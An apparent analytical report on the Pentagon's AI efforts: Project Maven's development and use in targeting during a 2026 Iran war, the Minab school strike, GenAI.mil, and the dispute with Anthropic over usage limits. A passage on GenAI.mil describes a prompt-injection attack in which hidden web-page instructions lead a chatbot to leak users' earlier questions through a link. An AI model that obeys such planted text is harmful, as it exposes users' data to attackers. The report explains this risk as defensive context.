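The rest of the department is now moving the same way. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced a purchasing overhaul that puts commercial products first and treats speed as a key measure of performance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. It also directs programs to keep several vendors under contract until the first production decision, which should improve DOD's bargaining position. Lawmakers mostly supported the plan but worried about gaps in the workforce that would carry it out.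 Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* objected to provisions in that year's defense bill that would have cut back some testing requirements and the cost data that contractors disclose.

If ordinary purchasing becomes fast, speed will no longer set Tradewinds apart, and the central office will have more reason to work on contract terms. An auditor could check how many of the 80 contracts from 2025 give the buyer the right to retest an updated model, and how many of the products are still in use.

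## Project Maven: a system that began outside the central office

Project Maven is the best comparison available for the Pentagon's central AI office because it began without one. Deputy Secretary Robert Work created it in a memo of April 26, 2017, according to GAO, 14 months before DOD set up the JAIC. The central office later took over much of the work, so Maven has operated both with and without one. It has since become the department's flagship AI system, and commanders used it to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran.

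### From drone video to planned strikes

DOD started Maven to automate some of the work of watching drone video. Cameron Stanley, who once led the project and now runs the central AI office, said analysts had been staring at screens for 16 hours a day. "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things," he said in a March 2026 demonstration (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

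According to GAO, Maven's models identify objects in imagery and video and point analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The Army truck finder in the example above would be one small model of this kind.

The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. It combines the models' detections with other information, such as the positions of friendly forces, so that staff can plan an attack in one place. Stanley's demonstration went like this:

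1. The platform shows many data feeds on one screen. Stanley said decision-makers had previously looked at eight or nine systems every day.
2. A user clicks on an object to turn it into a "detection", which moves into a workflow.
3. The software proposes courses of action, including the best unit or weapon to strike the target.
4. The user picks one and acts on it from the same screen.

People still make the decisions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the platform passes each strike request up the chain of command for approval. Staff can also store damage assessments afterward. Each user sees only the data their role and clearance allow, which makes it possible to share the system with allies.

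### Who has owned Maven

Robert Work gave the project to a cross-functional team, a group of people with different expertise working toward one defined goal. The team sat under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security. Its leader, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, knew intelligence work, technology and military purchasing.

| Date | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The cross-functional team, in the intelligence under secretary's office |
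| From about 2022 | DOD starts to split the work among the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the CDAO and the intelligence under secretary's office |
| 2023 | NGA's part becomes a program of record called Maven |
| March 2026 | Deputy Secretary Feinberg orders DOD to move the platform's administration and oversight from NGA to the CDAO |
| November 2026 | The CDAO becomes the SIO and keeps the platform |

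The split caused confusion for years. NGA ran the Maven program, while some of the money for developing the Maven Smart System came from the CDAO, according to Probasco's interviews. In December 2025, an official article about an Army exercise, listed under the CDAO, still called the platform "NGA's Maven Smart System". Journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told DefenseScoop in 2026 that it was unclear what would happen to NGA's Maven once the platform moved.

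### Ninety-day cycles with one army corps

Maven's first Army partner was a military intelligence brigade. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely to operations, and found a better partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises around the world. Its leaders wanted help with artillery. Some of the intelligence officials who had planned to spend Maven's money differently were unhappy.

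The corps tried out the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters and now runs three times a year. Soldiers practiced finding a possible target, checking that they could lawfully attack it, assigning it to a unit and firing. They started with simulations and worked up to live rounds at practice targets.

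Developers worked in 90-day cycles that matched the exercises. At the start of each cycle, the Army set goals instead of fixed requirements, so the team could change direction when something failed. Company engineers sat next to the soldiers, taught them the system and wrote down what annoyed them. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, the developers improved it. General Michael Kurilla, the corps commander, judged the team by how efficiently it handled targets, not by whether the software reached its development milestones.

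One soldier said at first that the software didn't work. Later, when operators noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate, they switched it off.

At least 21 companies took part. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought them in and dropped those that did not work out, and the program sometimes gave several companies the same task to see which did best. New companies could start work quickly on a secure network that ECS had built earlier for sharing information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. The JAIC's first GAMECHANGER team lacked this advantage.

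The funding was steadier in practice than its formal terms suggested. About 70 percent came through one flexible Army research contract vehicle, and the rest through other experimental agreements. The version the corps used had no guaranteed long-term budget, and some companies worked at a loss or without a signed contract. Established companies could afford to work this way, but the financial risk probably kept some startups out.

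### What the exercises measured

Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell many consider the most efficient in US military history. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20.

This is an impressive saving, but the evidence for it has limits. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise, and most interviewees had a stake in the result. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and soldiers in an exercise do not face a real enemy that hides, moves and shoots back. The claim concerns efficiency, and Probasco gives no error rate for either cell.

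The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains that the figures measure how often a tank was correctly identified, and that the lowest figure was for snow.

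| What was measured | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff needed to match the 2003 Iraq cell | 2023–24, exercises | About 20, against more than 2,000 |
| Correct identification in good conditions | 2024 | Maven about 60 percent, people 84 percent |
| Correct identification in snow or other bad conditions | 2024 | Maven 30 percent or less |
| Targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | February 2026 | More than 1,000 |
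| Targets struck with Maven's help in 38 days | 2026 | 13,000 |

The 2026 figures measure volume, so they cannot replace the older accuracy scores. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven's models have very likely improved too, but DOD does not seem to have published a newer accuracy figure.

Even in 2024, a model that was worse than a person could have helped. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks, of which analysts working alone find 84 and the software finds 60. If the analysts search everything and also check the software's finds, and the two make unrelated mistakes, together they miss 16 percent of 40 percent, or about six tanks. But if busy analysts look only where the software points, they can find at most 60, which is 24 fewer than they would have found alone. The real result depends on how units use the tool, so a score for the model alone can't show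 it. The 60 percent figure also doesn't measure false alarms, which endanger civilians more than missed tanks do.

### Well-monitored contracts, loosely written

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how the project managed four early contracts and one cooperative agreement from September 2018 to February 2020. Three contracts went to ECS Federal and one to the MORSE Corporation, which tested the software. Carnegie Mellon University led the partner institutions under the cooperative agreement.

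The evaluators concluded that officials had monitored all five properly. The project team talked to contractors every day, held long meetings with them and reviewed the finances every week, and checked the algorithms' performance at each round of testing and fielding. The team did more than the regulations required because few people in the department understood AI development.

However, the team had not written its methods down. The evaluators warned that oversight could lapse as the program grew and staff changed, and that other programs would not learn from Maven. They recommended that Maven document its methods and that acquisition officials consider adopting them elsewhere. The Inspector General closed the first recommendation after Maven's chief quickly supplied operating procedures and a guide to buying AI. The second was still open when the report came out in January 2022. Even if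 it was later closed, it probably had little effect, since in 2026 DOD was still not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

The Inspector General's good marks are compatible with GAO's 2026 finding that Maven's contracts were too vague to hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. The Inspector General examined whether officials followed the rules and the contracts they had, and found that they did. GAO's finding concerns whether the contracts required enough of vendors. The Inspector General also reported that the contractors supplied the performance work statements, which set out the required results and the standards for judging them, and this may help explain the vagueness.

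Maven's chief also served as the technical monitor for all the contracts, so the person with the most to gain from the project's success was checking the contractors' work. The evaluators did not object. The team was small and may have had nobody else with the knowledge to do the job, but this is a weak arrangement for a system that helps to choose targets. An earlier Inspector General evaluation of Maven, from November 2019, is classified.

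### A program of record, on a deadline

In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract for the platform, worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later, DOD raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For fiscal 2027 alone, the department requested more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the platform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

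On March 9, 2026, when the platform had been in use in a major war for nine days, Feinberg directed the department to make it a program of record by the end of September. That status would also give it a place in the department's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards, and create clear lines of accountability".

There was a good practical case for the decision. In *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven lacked formal training and enough computing power because the services do not organize these until a system is a program of record. The day after Feinberg's memo, Stenson reported in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (2026) that the Army was building Maven into its training and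 education.

Others worried about the speed and about Palantir's position. A former senior defense official said that rushing had probably left security flaws, but named none. The same official warned that making Maven the military's one command platform could tie DOD to Palantir for a decade, and distinguished software that shows commanders what is happening from software they use for targeting. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, pointed to the close relationship between Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, and the vice president. That relationship is a reason to examine the contracts, though not evidence that politics decided them.

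A less noticed part of the memo changed who approves Maven's security. Before a military system can run on DOD's networks, an authorizing official has to accept its security risks. NGA had done this for Maven, and Feinberg gave the job to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. That under secretary already oversees the CDAO, which runs Maven. The memo also lets the under secretary delay any step of the transition that would disrupt delivery to troops. NGA had its own interest in Maven, but the new arrangement puts the product and the person who approves its security under the same official.

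In August, the Pentagon had still not decided where to house the platform permanently, and an official said the department was evaluating "programmatic options". Leaders had suggested creating a new office that would combine Maven with other command software. DOD does not appear to have announced whether it met the September deadline.

### Thirteen thousand targets

US commanders were using Maven well before the Iran war. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. It was the first time the US military had publicly linked the software to particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

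The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was on a different scale. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first day. Stanley later said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, and called the effect "magic on the battlefield" (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

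Maven clearly helped commanders do more, but it is less clear that it helped them win. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials said the AI systems had mostly worked as designed, but that the people using them may not have been able to keep up.

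### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and other reports range from about 150 to 175. Most of the dead were children. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The investigation's findings have not been published, so most of what is known comes from officials speaking anonymously to journalists. These officials agree that the information on the site was out of date.

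- CNN reported in March that Central Command had created the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school, according to Livingstone.
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people, who had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.
- The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the targeting database (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).
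- Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary, gives the death toll as more than 150, including 123 children.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had probably made the final decision, but his statement doesn't establish how much that person checked the recommendation.

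These accounts are fairly consistent. The database listed a naval facility, the software recommended it, and nobody with the authority to stop the strike saw the 2019 warning. If that is right, better image recognition might not have saved the school, because a model could have identified the building perfectly without detecting who was inside. The failure was in the data and the checking, which is awkward for a platform promoted mainly for bringing separate systems together.

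A shortage of time may also have contributed. Spending half an hour checking each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day would take 500 hours, or 63 eight-hour shifts, which is more than a cell of 20 people could work in a day. But the military probably prepared many of those targets before the war, when it had time to compare satellite images, so the pace of the first day is at most part of the explanation.

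The military also made terrible mistakes before this war. Lawfare, a national security law publication, compares Minab with an August 2021 strike in Afghanistan that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after a misidentification. It argues that the fault lies in how the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not AI is involved. That explanation of the cause is persuasive, but AI can still make the harm worse, because a bad process can do more damage when it produces 340 targets a day than when it produces 20.

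In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the inquiry's findings (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On July 13, Stewart and Ali reported that members of Congress were demanding the findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The inquiry was still secret in late October.

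### Why Maven spread

In May 2024, the plan was for Maven to have thousands of users. It had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. All the combatant commands now use it, and staff have begun to apply it to logistics and budgeting, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This growth has several possible explanations, and each suggests something different about the central office.

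Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven succeeded "because it has very little structure" and would not have grown as it did if DOD had made it a program of record earlier. The 90-day cycles support this view, since a program with fixed requirements could not have switched from intelligence to artillery so easily.

But freedom from bureaucracy is different from independence from the central office. From its first day, Maven had a deputy secretary's memo, money and protection, which the JAIC could not always count on. Maven gets attention because it is an exception. Most of the projects in the JAIC's 2021 inventory were also independent of the central office, and most were still in research and development.

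The CDAO's support came too late to explain why the software worked. By October 2021, before the CDAO existed, other services and commands were already connecting their own systems to the platform in Scarlet Dragon exercises. The CDAO probably helped the platform develop and grow after that. It paid for some of the development, and the largest growth came after DOD started buying the system for whole commands instead of one corps. NGA was also involved in those years, so the CDAO doesn't deserve all the credit.

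Palantir's skill also mattered. Probasco thinks Maven is growing because people like it, and users often praised the interface, which Palantir built. But Palantir began as one of many companies and became a lead contractor only after the soldiers had shaped what the software did. Booz Allen was also a capable vendor, but Advana, the platform it expanded for the CDAO, was later broken up.

The war probably explains much of the growth in 2026. James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, linked the increase in users to the start of the war: "Then [Operation] Epic Fury kicks off, and now we're up to over 100,000." But Maven had 50,000 users before the first strike, so the war can account for at most about half of today's total. Feinberg's memo and the Army's new training came in the same months and must have contributed.

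The order of events suggests that these causes worked at different times. Trials with one demanding unit made the software useful, departmental money and contracts spread it, and the war roughly doubled its number of users. The JAIC often did the reverse, starting with a problem that all the services shared and then looking for a unit to adopt the answer. Avoiding that approach seems to have helped Maven more than avoiding the JAIC's place in the hierarchy. One success is thin evidence for a general rule, and progress in targeting is easier to judge than progress in most of the JAIC's subjects, because a commander can easily tell whether targeting is getting faster.

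### Testing and accountability with 100,000 users

Maven's early testing was better than that of most projects described so far. Soldiers used each new version in a realistic exercise within months, a separate company tested the software continuously, and operators could turn off a model that was getting worse, as DOD's "governable" principle requires.

These safeguards depended on a small group of experts working beside engineers, so they do not automatically extend to 100,000 people, many of whom joined in the past year. Someone who learned the system in a short class may not notice that a model has started to miss things in the snow. The exercises also tested whether soldiers could find and hit targets quickly. A test that deliberately put outdated records into the system, to see whether anyone noticed under pressure, might have caught the Minab error. If DOD has run such a test, it has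 not published the result.

High usage does not replace such a test. Starting outside the central office did not make Maven safer. Its first owners were no more open about its accuracy than the CDAO has been, and the three organizations that shared it after 2022 said little about it publicly.

The government's responsibility for Maven is also hard to trace. According to published accounts, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the old intelligence on the school, and Central Command set the coordinates. NGA still had administrative and oversight duties for the platform, which Palantir had built and the CDAO was deploying. An investigator would have to divide the blame among at least four government organizations and a company.

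Feinberg's reform was supposed to simplify this by giving the program one accountable office. For a few months, the CDAO's website had a page for the program director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, an intelligence officer who had commanded a military intelligence brigade and served with special operations forces (CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*). The page described her job as helping the services adopt and integrate the platform, but did not mention testing it or answering for its mistakes.

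Vincent found that by November the Pentagon would no longer confirm who held the post. The reason may be harmless, such as a gap between directors. The department had also declined to discuss the transition in the spring, citing operational security. The former senior defense official found that hard to accept because the Pentagon was posting videos of its strikes. Operational security is an even weaker reason for withholding a name that had been on a public website in August.

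## Generative AI: from Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's central AI office had its fastest deployment with generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. GenAI.mil, the CDAO's chatbot service, opened to three million people in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users less than nine months later. By comparison, the JAIC's policy search engine, GAMECHANGER, took about five years to reach 21,000 users.

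These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. A chatbot can draft a memo in seconds, but it can also cite a regulation that does not exist, in the same confident style. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. GAMECHANGER could not make this kind of error, although it could fail to find a policy.

### Task Force Lima

Deputy Secretary Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO in August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force*, Hicks asked it to develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI across the department. The task force could advise the offices that write policy but not write policy itself.

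The task force had 18 months to do its work. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force* (2024), the task force was still sending recommendations to Radha Plumb, then the Chief Digital and AI Officer, in July 2024. Officials had not yet settled how staff should use the tools, where the computing would take place or what it would cost.

Many of the uses the task force studied were routine office work, such as summarizing a person's email. Lugo, its mission commander, said people could become comfortable with the technology and learn its limits only by using it (Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024)). Lugo also wanted to know how the technology could work in the background without people noticing. However, someone who doesn't know that a machine wrote a summary has no reason to check it against the original emails.

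The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) reported that units had found many promising uses in operations and administration, but that their trials ran into trouble as soon as they tried to expand. They were short of computing power and skilled people, approval to put software on military networks took too long, and purchasing rules written for hardware did not suit a product that changes constantly. The summary gives no count of the uses the task force reviewed.

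In 2024, the task force acknowledged that generative AI hallucinated, had security weaknesses, and gave answers that nobody could explain. It also found too few ways to test for these problems. It advised leaders to use the technology only where it was well suited, and to make sure that users understood its limits before relying on it for anything critical to safety or security. It still recommended more trials, with test teams working inside them, along with licenses for the leading commercial models and plain-language guidance for users.

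The CDAO closed the task force in December 2024, about two months early, and said it would spread the remaining work across several offices. It listed eight tasks and made itself the lead for all of them, with other offices in support.

One of the jobs was to speed up secure experimental chatbots, such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT, so that staff would not paste sensitive information into public ones. Another was to work toward security approvals that the whole department would accept. The task force had identified the right problem, but the CDAO had not fixed it when the Army blocked NIPRGPT four months later.

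### Pilots and a toolkit

The task force's list of uses went to a new team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO set up with the Defense Innovation Unit. The CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists 15 areas for pilot projects. Eight concern warfighting, including command and control, intelligence and cyber operations. The other seven concern management, including finance, health records and legal analysis.

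Those 15 areas seem to cover almost everything DOD does, so the list can't have helped the cell choose between projects. The page also includes a promise to invest in shared testing tools, but it does not describe a finished pilot or show whether any unit kept using one.

The same page offers a generative AI version of the Responsible AI Toolkit, with tools meant to give users better grounds for trusting the technology. Suppose a supply office wants a chatbot that summarizes reports of broken equipment. Following the steps of the original toolkit, the office would do roughly this:

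1. It writes a statement of concern, such as "The chatbot may invent a part number that looks real."
2. It records which reports the chatbot can read, how old they are and who may see them.
3. It notes the vendor, the model and the version, and what the vendor has disclosed about them.
4. Mechanics compare a sample of the summaries with the original reports, and count omissions as well as inventions.
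5. The office decides who must check a part number before anyone orders the part.
6. When the vendor replaces the model, the mechanics repeat the comparison.

The fourth step is probably the hardest. Two good summaries of the same report can have almost no sentences in common, so people have to judge them, whereas a system that detects trucks is either right or wrong about each truck. The last step is the easiest to forget because the chatbot will look the same when its model changes.

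DOD has not published such an assessment for GenAI.mil. The CDAO does not appear to have required the use of the generative AI toolkit before any launch.

### Contracts with the leading AI companies

The CDAO bought access to several language models instead of building its own. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It also made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that year, each worth up to $200 million.

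Buying commercial models was sensible. The task force had recommended commercial products wherever they were good enough for military work, and no government office could have matched these companies' models. Having four suppliers also let DOD switch if one proved unsatisfactory. The ceilings allowed DOD to spend up to $800 million in total, but they do not show how much it spent.

### GenAI.mil opens

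The service appeared on employees' computers on December 8, 2025, and the department announced it the next day. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*, some employees suspected a security problem until Defense Secretary Hegseth told everyone by email that it was genuine and that they should use it. Their suspicion was reasonable because DOD trains its staff to distrust software that arrives without warning.

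The first model was Gemini for Government, which the CDAO had selected (Google Cloud, 2025). It could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the site was open to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, and that the department planned to add other companies' models. Hegseth said users could do research, format documents and analyze video and imagery. The Pentagon predicted a culture change that would "dominate the digital battlefield for years to come" (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025)).

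Adding more models to GenAI.mil took almost nine months. Fortune (2026) reported around the start of September that military versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Gemini. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that users can now get a first, second and third opinion. Comparing the answers is useful when they differ, but agreement is less reassuring because companies train their models on much of the same text, and the models can make the same mistake.

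### What DOD checked first

DOD clearly checked security before it opened the site. Gemini was authorized at Impact Level 5, meaning the department trusted Google's cloud to hold controlled unclassified information. Particle.news' *Pentagon Launches GenAI.mil, Opening Google’s Gemini to 3 Million Users* adds that only people with a DOD identity card could log in and that Google would not train its public models on the department's data.

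None of this shows whether the answers were right. A perfectly secure chatbot can still misquote a travel regulation.

The court order contains the clearest public description of how DOD tested a model's answers, in this case Claude's. Before each new Claude model was deployed, the cloud providers and the department ran security tests and their own evaluations. Testers gave the model prompts that resembled real work, then compared its responses with those of other models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise the evaluations. The department therefore had a workable method before GenAI.mil opened and may well have used it on Gemini, but it has not published any results.

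Outside experts were worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the chatbot will read, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform*. For example, an ordinary-looking web page might contain an instruction to put details of the user's earlier questions into a link. If the chatbot follows the instruction and the user clicks the link, the attacker gets the details. The version of Gemini on GenAI.mil can check its answers against Google Search, which should reduce hallucinations but also exposes it to text written by strangers.

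DOD offered free training at launch but does not appear to have required anyone to finish it before logging in. The department followed Task Force Lima's advice well on access but less well on evidence.

| What Task Force Lima advised in December 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give staff a secure alternative to public chatbots | Open to all staff for unclassified work since December 2025 |
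| License the leading commercial models | Gemini at launch, ChatGPT and Grok almost nine months later |
| Put test teams inside pilot projects | No public test results for any model on GenAI.mil |
| Teach users what the tools can and cannot do | Free training, apparently optional |
| Harmonize the rules for using generative AI | Binding rules for AI-written code since September 2026 |

The rules for code are the strictest in the table, and they came from the Chief Information Officer, not the CDAO. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and remain accountable for it. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and may not put non-public code into a service that DOD has not approved.

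A reviewer can check whether a team followed these rules, which is much harder to do with a voluntary toolkit. No equivalent rules are public for the more common uses of GenAI.mil, such as summarizing a report for a commander who will not read the original.

### What the user numbers mean

The CDAO's history page reported a million GenAI.mil users and nearly 40 million prompts. By the time ChatGPT and Grok arrived, the service had 1.7 million users, about 57 percent of the workforce. The growth very likely reflects real demand, because the earlier figures average nearly 40 prompts per user, and few people would prompt a useless tool that often. But the defense secretary had told everybody to use the service, and in June 2026 the CDAO moved its policy search there, so some people had little choice.

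If only one answer in a hundred misled its reader, 40 million prompts would have produced 400,000 misleading answers. Nobody outside the department can say whether the true number is higher or lower, but DOD could estimate it with little work. If it expected an error rate of about 5 percent and wanted an estimate accurate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, experts would need to grade about 1,800 randomly chosen answers. At ten minutes each, that would take about 300 hours, or 38 working days for one person. Different kinds of work would need separate samples, because a chatbot that formats letters well may be bad at interpreting contracts.

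Measuring the benefit is harder. If a memo takes 20 minutes to write by hand, and a chatbot drafts it in two minutes but the writer spends 15 checking it, the saving is three minutes. A writer who skips the check saves 18 minutes but may send out a mistake. The department could time two groups of staff on the same tasks, give only one group GenAI.mil, and have the results graded by someone who doesn't know which group produced them.

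### Agents and classified networks

In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer to GenAI.mil. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, said that staff could build their own agents for unclassified work by describing them in ordinary language, with little or no programming. An agent might read incoming requests, look up each requester's unit and draft replies.

Small errors matter more in an agent. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the errors are unrelated, the agent gets through all ten about 60 percent of the time. A person who reads the final reply may not notice a mistake made at step three.

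Agents that anyone can build are also difficult for a central office to oversee. The CDAO knew of 378 AI use cases in February 2026, a month before Agent Designer arrived. If one user in a thousand had built a single agent by September, there would be 1,700 agents to add to that count. Most would probably be harmless, but the components would have to find the few harmful ones.

Some of the CDAO's other agent projects are much closer to combat. Through Agent Network, its project with Indo-Pacific Command, the CDAO plans to deploy the first "targeting agents" within a year, according to CDAO's *Organization*. Andrew Mapes told Federal News Network that the project would put agents into command systems such as Maven. The CDAO credits Agent Network with "tangible results" but doesn't name any.

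Mapes also said in May that new models would be available at every classification level. Claude was already in use on classified systems, and by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace it there, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The department wanted to replace Claude because of a dispute over contract terms.

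### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth issued the department's new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, a month after GenAI.mil opened. According to GAO, the strategy called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, set new timelines for development, and required DOD to measure how new AI tools affected its missions. The CDAO received seven "pace-setting projects", of which GenAI.mil was the first it rolled out. The others included Agent Network, Enterprise Agents for office work, and Ender's Foundry, which aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation and testing.

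Hegseth also changed what the department meant by Responsible AI. A section of the strategy titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" directed DOD to use models free of vendor limits on lawful military applications and to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also made objectivity a main criterion for buying models.

The five AI Ethical Principles of 2020 set requirements for DOD itself, such as testing its systems and keeping a person responsible for them, while the new language limited what suppliers could demand of DOD. The two are compatible, since a department can refuse a vendor's limits and still test everything it buys. But the 2022 plan for applying the principles was already far behind schedule, and the people running it now worked under a leader whose strategy defined responsible AI mainly as freedom from restrictions.

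A serious argument for the clause is that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the military may do, and voters can remove some of them, while nobody elects an AI company's executives. A commander also needs to know before a battle that a tool will be available for every lawful order.

The argument against it is that a lawful use can still be a bad idea for a particular model. No law forbids an army from relying on an unreliable sensor, but a manufacturer might refuse to sell it for that purpose. DOD recognizes the same problem in its "reliable" principle, which commits it to well-defined uses and testing within them.

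### The dispute with Anthropic

The company that refused was Anthropic, whose Claude models US defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Since March 2025, DOD had used Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

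DOD had not treated these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the CDAO agreement. The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to drop all of its restrictions during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

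Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, the company worried that AI could do things existing law had not anticipated and might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

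Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, DOD would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits.

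Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments like DOD six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The war with Iran began the following day. In early March Hegseth signed a formal designation, and the Chief Information Officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

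Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the CDAO, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. Michael argued that:

- Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation.
- A language model is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or back doors.
- The company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. Michael later explained that its leaders had said in December that DOD would have to call them to get an exception to one of the two limits.
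- One of its executives had questioned the use of its technology in an operation abroad. News reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.
- It had become hostile to the department in the press during the negotiations.

The phone call is the department's best example. If the account of it is accurate, an officer facing an incoming attack might have needed a company's permission, which no military could accept. Anthropic says there was a misunderstanding about the operation abroad, and Amodei told DOD before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

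The claim about disabling the model is weaker. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once DOD had it, or see the department's prompts. The government did not rebut this evidence.

### Two courts, two laws

DOD had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. They reached opposite results.

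| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25, 2026: for the department, 2–1 |
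| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |

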